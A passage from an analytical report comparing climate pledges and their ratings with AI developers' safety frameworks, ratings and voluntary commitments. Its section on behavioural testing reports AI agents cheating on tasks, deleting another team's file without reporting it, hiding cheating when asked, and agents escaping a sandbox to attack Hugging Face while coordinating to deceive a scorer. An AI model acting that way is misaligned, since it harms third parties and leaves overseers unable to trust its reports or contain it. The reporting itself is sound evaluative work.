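| An executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| A risk committee of managers | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% (G42) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% | 90% (G42) |
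| Average | 44% | 13% | 58% | 76% |

No company scores 76 per cent on these four criteria, but each practice already appears in at least one company's framework. The same calculation across all 65 criteria gives 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
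| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The ceiling distinguishes practices that companies have neglected from those that nobody has worked out. A developer could greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors, but copying would help much less with risk analysis. There is almost nothing to copy on some criteria, since no framework commits the company to a process for finding unidentified kinds of risk or promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

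The 54 per cent figure probably somewhat overstates what is feasible. Scoring involves judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select generous ones. Some practices may also be hard to combine in one company. Even so, a developer could score well below 54 per cent and still do far better than any does today.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that they score whether a commitment is present and detailed, not whether it is good. A developer could earn high marks for thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for outside audits by people who know nothing about AI. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI was therefore grading a document it had helped write, although G42 may have scored well simply because it took good advice.

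### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index grades AI companies on more than their frameworks. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas, including how models perform on safety benchmarks, how the company treats whistleblowers and whether it works with the military. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

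Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences in score can change a grade. OpenAI, which got a C+ in the previous edition, scored 2.28 this time, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. No company got above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Five developers appear in both ratings:

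| Developer | SaferAI's framework score, 2025 | Index grade for framework, 2026 | Overall index grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings are the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. That looks like much closer agreement than ESG raters have reached. But with only five companies, two random rankings would be at least this similar about one time in 24. The ratings also aren't independent, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. Sharing indicators removes most of the disagreement over scope.

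The raters also agree more on how the companies rank than on how good each one is. Anthropic's framework earned about a third of the available marks from SaferAI and a B− from the institute's panel. A newspaper could call the company failing or above average, depending on which rating it used.

Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that they ranked Meta higher than other raters did. They explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording, and that other ratings also count things such as safety research. This broader scope can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's panel preferred Google DeepMind on frameworks alone. The panel may have judged the same passages differently, or it may have judged different text, since both companies updated their frameworks between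 the two ratings. In any case, SaferAI scored the companies only one percentage point apart. Under the weights published in 2025, changing one company's score for coverage of known risks from 25 to 50 per cent would change its total by 1.25 points, enough to reverse the order.

The panel's discretion makes some grades hard to explain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− on safety frameworks, although neither has published one. DeepSeek, which also has none and operates under the same Chinese regulations, got an F. The reviewers may have given Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for what those companies disclosed elsewhere. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

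Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These two indicators probably have little effect on the result, but they give a company that scores badly an easy reason to dismiss its grade.

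### Testing the models instead

Researchers can also test how AI systems behave instead of relying on the documents. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent appears to succeed without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage it shared with another team. The agent deleted a large file the other team was still using and finished without reporting this.

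The benchmark tests each model on 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 per cent. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models is less certain than the gap between them and the worst.

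OpenAI and Anthropic also lead both framework ratings, and xAI is far behind in all three. However, Google's results are evidence against the idea that good frameworks produce honest models. Google has one safety framework, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training methods and the age of the model must account for much of the difference. AI safety frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a company could follow its framework exactly and still sell an agent that cuts corners.

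How researchers count matters as much in these tests as in ratings of documents. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Anyone who fails a model for a single instance of cheating would have to fail all five. Gray Swan measures how often a model cheats, so it can distinguish a model that cheats once in a hundred runs from one that cheats in half of them.

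The choice of test also changes the ranking. On indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and pays for its public tests itself. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its *Latest News* lists OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the top of its table for cheating, as users of its security platform. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured them, but it has the same kind of conflict of interest as a validator that also advises its applicants.

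Tests of behaviour can show what a released model does in a given situation, but not whether its developer would stop work on the next one if it proved too dangerous, which is what a framework is for. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, while about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on how to deceive the automatic scorer. Both ratings had ranked OpenAI's framework second. The models OpenAI released in November cheat very little, which may mean the company learned from the incident.

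### Do companies respond to their grades?

The best evidence comes from older environmental ratings. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that American companies given poor environmental ratings by the firm KLD later improved their environmental performance, measured by toxic emissions, more than companies with better ratings or none. The effect was stronger in heavily regulated industries and where improvement cost less.

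Later research on ESG ratings is less encouraging. In *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel followed companies after the rating firm MSCI changed their grades. ESG funds sold shares in companies whose ratings fell. But they found no significant effect on how much companies invested in equipment and buildings, and companies changed their practices only in governance. Halden could appoint a sustainability committee within weeks of a downgrade, but new ovens would take years and cost far more.

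Most of the evidence on whether the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor works comes from the people who produce it. NewClimate Institute reports that some companies dismissed the findings in public while their sustainability staff discussed them constructively in private. A former sustainability chief at a European train operator told the team that he had used its recommendations to persuade his managers to change how the company bought renewable electricity, although the Monitor had never graded it. These accounts are plausible, but nobody has compared graded companies with similar ungraded ones. Results are mixed on the benchmark that the investor group Climate Action 100+ uses to press heavy emitters. Climate Action 100+ (2025) found that slightly fewer companies had a short-term emissions target than a year earlier, while six more had one in line with limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

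In AI, Meta comes closest to having improved its framework after a low score. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta's score from SaferAI had risen from 14 to 22 per cent in a year. But Meta published its first framework in February 2025, just before the deadline it had accepted in Seoul, and would presumably have done so without a rating. Some of the change may also come from SaferAI's method, because its first edition scored all of a company's public documents and it later scored only the framework. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell over the same period.

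Meta improved again in 2026, rising from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index with a more detailed framework. But it also faced approaching American and European legal deadlines, so the separate effect of the rating is impossible to measure. The improvement fits the finding that ratings had more effect on polluters where regulation was strict. There is no clear public case of a developer rewriting its framework because of a bad grade.

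Ratings have had a more visible effect on disclosure. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey, which asks about matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblowing policies. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had always answered before, did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. A company that expects a bad grade may decide it has little to gain by helping its graders.

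The rating also did little to deter backtracking. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause, but the company kept its C+ and its first place. A developer can advertise that it ranked first even when every grade is low.

### Writing for the examiner

A company that does respond may improve only the document. Microsoft scored 50 per cent on internal audit, the highest of the twelve, for a sentence that places its framework under its ordinary governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". OpenAI scored zero, and could gain 50 percentage points on that criterion by adding a similar sentence, even if no audit had taken place. Stelling and colleagues also suggest how each company could raise each score, and a company could use those suggestions either to manage risk better or just to improve its rating.

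SB 53 limits how far companies can take this, since they could be fined for inventing an audit. But the law could also make developers reluctant to promise anything specific, and a rater would then mark them down even if their practices were sound.

Raters face a trade-off over how often to change their criteria. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed so that it can track progress, but this also lets companies learn which answers score well. NewClimate Institute revises its method every year, which makes it harder for companies to tailor their disclosures to the Monitor but also makes grades hard to compare over time. Gray Swan avoids part of the problem by keeping its questions secret. Raters of frameworks could similarly keep most criteria fixed and public, and add a few each year that companies see only when the scores come out.

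## Do companies do what they pledged?

Validators and raters judge a pledge before anyone can know whether the company will keep it. Most net-zero targets don't fall due until 2050, but many companies also set emissions targets that ended in 2020. Most of these companies reported success, a few reported failure, and nearly a third never reported the outcome.

### What became of the targets for 2020

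In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies that had reported a 2020 emissions target to CDP, the environmental disclosure system. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. They left out scope 3 emissions, which companies control less and measure less reliably. On average, the companies had promised to cut emissions by about 24 per cent.

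| Outcome | How the researchers recognised it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | In its last report on the target, the company gave its progress as 100 per cent or marked the target as achieved | 633 (60.8%) |
| Failed | The company still reported on the target in 2021 and had not met it | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | The company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 and had not met it by then | 320 (30.7%) |

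The sample excludes companies that left CDP altogether, so the 320 companies kept answering CDP's questions about their emissions but stopped mentioning the target.

The success rate is probably somewhat too high. Companies reported their own progress, although the researchers confirmed that those claiming success had cut emissions more than those admitting failure. Many companies also had several targets, and the researchers classed a company as successful if it met at least one and reported no failure. If Halden Appliances had met its target for factory emissions and stopped mentioning the one for electricity, it would count among the 633.

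Some companies replaced their 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, so a target's disappearance does not always mean the company failed. On average, the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as the successful ones, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The researchers could work out the result for 117 of them from emissions data. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), 63 per cent of these would have missed their targets. If the same share of all 320 companies whose targets disappeared had failed, the overall failure rate would rise from 8.5 to about 28 per cent.

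Two common excuses, the pandemic and overly ambitious targets, fit the data poorly. Only 15 per cent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic can't explain most of them. Companies with ambitious targets were no more likely to report failure than companies with easy ones.

Companies in the energy industry were the most likely to stop reporting on their targets. About 39 per cent did so, and only two companies admitted failure. This was also more common in countries that price carbon or require companies to disclose environmental data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer to drop a target quietly than to miss it openly. Companies in other countries may also have claimed successes that nobody checked.

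Companies now working towards 2030 targets are having similar trouble. Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality* says many companies are reporting slower emissions cuts than they had planned, although Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, is on track to halve its emissions by 2030. Alison Taylor, a business professor at New York University, told Trellis that advisers used to recommend over-ambitious targets to spur change, even when a company couldn't see how to reach them.

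### Praise for announcing, silence about failing

Companies publicised their successes and seldom mentioned their failures. Twelve companies issued a press release about meeting their 2020 target, and none issued one about missing it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used a plain word such as "missed".

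Journalists mostly reported what companies told them. They covered 48 of the successes and three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of any target that disappeared.

The researchers then looked for penalties by comparing companies that missed their targets with companies that met them. They found no significant difference in share prices, in the tone of environmental news coverage, or in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, except that MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures, the researchers could have overlooked a small penalty but should have detected a large one.

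Announcing the same 2020 targets, by contrast, had brought companies better environmental scores from two rating firms and more favourable news coverage. A company could therefore benefit from making a pledge without any measurable penalty for breaking it. This is evidence against Esty and de Arriba-Sellier's view that bad publicity and wary investors would hold companies to their pledges.

Publicity may still put pressure on companies. In the days around the articles about them, FedEx's shares fell by 4.2 per cent and Kraft Heinz's by 5.8 per cent relative to what market movements would predict, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are far too few to show that the articles caused this. If they did, the companies penalised were ones that had been honest, and 320 others avoided the penalty by saying nothing.

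Shareholders seem less impressed by new pledges than journalists and raters are. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, used a language model to pick out 2,417 announcements from news headlines between 2006 and 2023. Over the five trading days around an announcement, the company's shares returned on average 0.235 percentage points less than expected from market movements. If Halden were worth $2 billion, the shortfall would be $4.7 million. Reactions varied a lot, and nearly half were positive. An earlier study by the same researchers found no significant reaction, but it could test only 90 companies.

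The shares of companies with more credible disclosures fell further. The reaction was about 0.6 percentage points more negative for companies whose emissions data had been given "reasonable assurance" by an outside auditor, a stricter check than the limited assurance SBTi now requires. It was about 0.5 points more negative for companies with a longer than usual record of publishing emissions. The most likely explanation is that investors expect these companies to keep their promise and spend money on it, since investors would have no reason to sell if they thought every pledge was empty.

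The companies' later emissions give this explanation some support. After an announcement, emissions per dollar of revenue fell mainly among companies with credible disclosures. But when the researchers compared each company with three similar ones that had made no announcement, the fall was significant only among those whose shares had reacted worst. Executives' pay also seems to matter. Among companies whose shares reacted negatively, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social measures later made significant cuts.

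### Do targets cause cuts?

A company can meet its target even if the target made no difference. Suppose a company was cutting its emissions by 3 per cent a year before it set a target and continued at the same rate afterwards, while a rival without a target cut 1 per cent a year throughout. Someone who compared the two only after the target was announced would credit it with an extra 2 percentage points of cuts a year, but the gap was the same before. Researchers call this problem selection, because companies that are already cutting emissions quickly select themselves into the group with targets.

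Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the earlier difference from the later one, a method called difference-in-differences. For Halden, the result would be zero. The method works only if both companies would have continued their earlier trends without the target, so researchers try to match each company with a similar one.

Across the large companies that Dietz and Hastreiter studied, with and without net-zero targets, emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 25 per cent between 2019 and 2023. This general trend is strong enough to make many targets look effective. Halden could report a 25 per cent improvement and only match the average. Total emissions fell by only about 7 per cent because the companies also grew. Dietz and Hastreiter's matched estimates tend to show extra cuts two to three years after a company adopts a target, but they are too imprecise to rule out no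 effect.

Studies of targets validated by SBTi disagree. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, studied more than 700 companies and found no significant effect overall. A few early adopters improved four to five years after setting a target. In some of their tests, companies that already had the lowest emissions in their industry made faster cuts after adopting a target, but the worst performers did not improve. Since most of the companies had adopted targets only in 2020 and 2021, Sun and colleagues consider it too early to judge. They also cite earlier research showing that many companies met their target in the same year that SBTi approved it. Those targets may have prompted quick action, or SBTi may have approved cuts the companies had already made.

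Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, reporting causal evidence that science-based targets speed up emissions cuts. They also find that a company's past emissions are by far the best predictor of its future ones, which limits how much difference a target can make. In a report quoted by ESG Dive, SBTi itself describes the evidence as consistently favourable, which is too strong given what Sun and colleagues found.

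Researchers may disagree partly because they count different emissions. Schüder and colleagues compared matched companies among 3,113 listed firms in Europe, North America and Asia between 2015 and 2024. Companies that joined SBTi improved on scope 1 but showed no measurable improvement on scope 3, where most of Halden's emissions lie. Their scope 2 emissions fell measurably only under the accounting method that let them count the renewable energy certificates they had bought.

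Outside pressure can also lead companies to set targets without cutting emissions. Hastreiter (2024) found that companies singled out by the investor group Climate Action 100+ set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but found no effect on their short-term targets or emissions.

The clearest negative result concerns banks, which affect the climate mainly through the companies they lend to. More than 138 banks, with over 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used European Central Bank loan records to see whether these banks changed their lending.

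A bank could help by lending less to polluting companies, or by continuing to lend and pressing them to cut their emissions. The researchers found no sign that net-zero banks moved credit away from the industries they had targeted, compared with other banks over the same period, and their estimates rule out any effect larger than 2.6 per cent. The banks did not charge polluting industries higher interest or increase their financing of renewable power faster than other banks.

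To test whether net-zero banks put pressure on their borrowers, the researchers looked at companies that depended on those banks. These companies were no more likely to set an SBTi target, and they did not significantly reduce their emissions. This evidence is better than most because the emissions figures came from the European Union's carbon market, which requires companies to have them verified. The banks' MSCI ratings still improved substantially after they joined the alliance. The study covers only the first years of the pledges, and banks could still act before their 2030 targets are due. But its estimates, unlike those in many studies of company targets, are precise enough to show that little had changed so far.

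### Lower emissions on paper

A company can lower its reported emissions without changing anything physical by buying renewable energy certificates. Each certificate records that a generator fed one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity into a grid, and the generator can sell it separately from the electricity. SBTi's *Integrating a decade of learning in voluntary low carbon electricity markets* explains that companies report scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grids that supply the company. The market-based figure reflects what the company has bought, including certificates.

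Suppose Halden uses 150,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. It buys certificates for 90,000 megawatt-hours from a wind farm that has been running for ten years and would have run anyway. For simplicity, the grid average applies to the rest of its electricity.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (megawatt-hours) | 150,000 | 150,000 |
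| Covered by certificates (megawatt-hours) | 0 | 90,000 |
| Scope 2, location-based (tonnes) | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Scope 2, market-based (tonnes) | 60,000 | 24,000 |
| Scope 1 plus market-based scope 2 (tonnes) | 100,000 | 64,000 |

Halden can now report a 36 per cent cut in its scope 1 and 2 emissions, although its factories use the same electricity, the power stations burn the same coal and gas, and the wind farm produces the same amount as before. The purchase would more than meet a target of 24 per cent, the average for 2020.

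Certificates reduce emissions if the money leads somebody to build a wind farm that would not otherwise exist, but how often this happens is disputed. An earlier study, covered in the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*, estimated that 42 per cent of the scope 2 cuts promised under science-based targets would not be real if companies kept using certificates as they had. SBTi replied that it knew of the concern and that the best solution was to revise the accounting rules for everyone.

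Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the emissions of 206 companies under stricter rules, counting renewable electricity certificates only if the electricity came from a nearby, recently built plant under a long-term purchase agreement. The companies' combined cut in scope 2 emissions shrank only from 21 to 17 per cent, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28 to 50 per cent. Many companies must therefore have been only just on track, and only because of certificates that the stricter rules exclude. A few would have looked better under the stricter rules, because they had been replacing doubtful certificates with good ones.

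The organisation behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol has proposed that companies match certificates to the hour and the grid in which they use electricity. NRDC's *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting* illustrates the problem with the example of a company that claims to run a Pennsylvania factory at night on Texas solar power generated months earlier. Only 12 per cent of the 429 companies that answered a question about the change were in favour, according to *A proposed clean-energy rule could shake up corporate America—and your portfolio* (Feibus, 2026), a commentary against the proposal. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that more than 60 companies, including Apple, Amazon and General Motors, asked for parts of the new rules to be optional.

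Some of their objections are reasonable. A study commissioned by Meta found that the rule would encourage the company to invest in California, which already produces more solar power each spring than it can use, and discourage it from investing in Midwestern grids that still rely heavily on coal. So a rule that makes Halden's figures more accurate could also steer its money to places where it does less good.

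SBTi has closed part of the gap. According to SBTi's *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0*, companies must now base their scope 2 targets on location-based emissions. But NewClimate Institute (2026) points out that companies can still set a target for their share of low-carbon electricity and meet it with certificates matched over a year. SBTi had planned to phase in hourly matching for large electricity users but dropped the requirement.

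### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, the industry's first major set of promises to a government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover more than safety frameworks do, including testing by outsiders, labels for AI-generated images and sound, and research on society's greatest challenges.

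*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the 16 companies had done what they promised. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each scored one or zero. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and limits access to those who need it. A company scored one if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

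On average the companies scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. This would be the selection problem again, but the study can't test the explanation because it has no figures from before the companies made their commitments.

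The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

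A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. Some of the zeros are also weak evidence about safety, because several signatories hardly develop models of their own and have few weights to protect.

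The high scores also need careful reading. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many got full marks because they don't make models that generate them. Meta got a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The wording of the promises made scoring harder. One commitment is to "advance AI safety research", which almost any developer could say it does. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled by discussion.

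### Late reports and disputed safeguards

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the best-documented tests of whether a company kept an AI safety pledge. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, reports that Google made the model available to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety information. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short safety report that did not mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them on 28 April but did not name them.

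Google had promised at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, and Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments as well. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google did not say in its reply whether the institute had tested the model before release, but it separately confirmed that it had shared the model with the institute only afterwards.

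Google promised in Seoul to assess risks before deploying a model, and it said it had tested this model internally before release. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of that promise. The stronger accusation concerns Google's promise to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing its models. For months Google did not answer that question, even when reporters asked. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, which would remove the excuse that a release is experimental.

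Other companies have avoided a promise by deciding that it did not apply. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many tests. OpenAI may well be right, but it made that decision itself. Meta did publish a report on Llama 4, but Nolan describes it as about as brief as Google's first one.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required further safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI rejected this reading but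 conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously over long periods.

OpenAI had set out this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, just as the rule came into force. If Halden announced in 2035 that its interim target applied only in years of normal gas prices, few people would accept that. OpenAI may have meant the narrower rule all along, but outsiders had only the text, which allowed both readings.

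Companies have sometimes reported their own lapses, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations. A missing framework is the easiest failure to establish, because anyone can look for the document. Six of the Seoul signatories had not published one by December 2025.

### What outsiders can see

The success rate for 2020 climate targets and the average score on the White House commitments are not comparable. The first counts companies that said they had met a target, and the second counts promised actions for which companies published evidence. The two records also differ in what an outsider can check:

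| Question | Emissions targets | AI safety promises |
|---|---|---|
| When does the promise fall due? | In a year fixed in advance | At a model's release, or when the developer finds that it has crossed a threshold |
| Did the company report? | Visible in CDP data and annual reports | Visible for released models, but not for models in internal use |
| Did it do what it promised? | Visible in emissions data, which companies mostly report themselves | Visible for published documents, but rarely for security, testing or safeguards |
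| What if it stops reporting? | Researchers can sometimes calculate the result | Researchers have nothing to calculate from |
| Did the promise make a difference? | Researchers can compare hundreds of companies | There are too few developers for a statistical comparison |

Emissions data are most useful when a company stops reporting on its target. Jiang and colleagues could work out how 117 abandoned targets would have ended because the companies still published their emissions. If an AI developer stopped mentioning a promised test, there would be no public data showing whether it had run the test or what the result was.

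Outsiders notice some AI failures much faster than missed climate targets. Reporters were asking about the missing Gemini report within about two weeks of the release, whereas the first large count of missed 2020 climate targets appeared in 2025. AI releases attract a lot of attention, and it is easy to notice when a report that should accompany a product is absent. This does not mean that AI companies are caught more often, because there is no total count of AI failures. Researchers counted 88 failed climate targets and found that journalists had covered three of them, but the known AI cases are largely the ones that a journalist, a campaigner or the company itself made public.

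The hardest promises to check concern models that the public can't use. In July 2026 critics asked whether a model that OpenAI was running internally had already reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. At that threshold, the framework requires safeguards before development continues. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI first announced that a model had reached that level in September, when it named Astra. Calvin could compare the framework's wording with published accounts of what the model had done, but only OpenAI had the test results and knew which safeguards were in place in July.

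## What happens to pledges when they become costly?

A company that expects to miss a target can change it before the deadline. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Harvard database of the targets that nearly 3,000 listed American companies announced between 2000 and 2024. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of the companies with an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42 per cent of the revisions lowered the target, 15 per cent raised it and 44 per cent left its level unchanged. The number of companies with a target also fell, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024.

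Few people would have noticed most of these changes, because the press had rarely covered the original targets. Aldy and colleagues used a language model to search three American business and general newspapers from 2005 to 2023. The model found mentions of emissions targets for 27 companies. It found none for 301 other companies that had targets and appeared in environmental coverage. The model may have overlooked some mentions, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

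In a Conference Board survey reported in Webull's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets*, 55 per cent of executives named cost, capital allocation or return on investment as the top factor that would make their company delay or adjust a climate target. A pledge can also become harder to keep because it attracts lawsuits and political hostility, as the banks discovered.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

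The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks, under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. Members promised to set targets for 2030 or sooner covering their lending to the most polluting industries. In October 2022 a group of mostly Republican state attorneys general demanded documents about the alliance from the six largest American banks. Critics argued that banks might be breaking competition law by jointly agreeing to restrict lending to oil and coal companies.

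Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the other five of the six largest US banks had left by 7 January 2025. Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to drop the requirement to align their lending with limiting warming to 1.5°C, which might have made membership easier to defend. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. The alliance suspended its work that month, and in October its members voted to end it. Its guidance stayed online for banks to use.

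The banks were probably leaving because membership itself had become a liability, not to avoid the cost of lending differently, since Sastry and colleagues had found that members hardly changed their lending. A bank could remove that liability by resigning and still keep its own targets, as many of those leaving said they would.

Their targets have since weakened too. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reports on a study of 36 of the world's largest banks by the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics. Overall, the banks had lowered their ambition over three years, and some had cancelled targets. In 2026, none set a new target for 2030 or earlier. It is unclear how much the end of the alliance contributed, because some banks weakened their targets before leaving. HSBC did so in February 2025, five months before it left.

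### BP and Shell

BP made one of the few climate pledges that limited what a company would sell. In 2020 it planned to produce 40 per cent less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, when it produced about 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and BP's profits, it reduced the planned cut to 25 per cent. In February 2025 it replaced that target with one of 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, 4 to 12 per cent less than in 2019. Murray Auchincloss, then its chief executive, said BP had been too optimistic about a fast energy transition.

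BP's pledge to cut production is the closest climate precedent for an AI developer's promise to pause, because both require a company to hold back its main product. The cut became more expensive as demand for oil rose, whereas a pledge to use renewable electricity in its offices would have cost BP little at any oil price.

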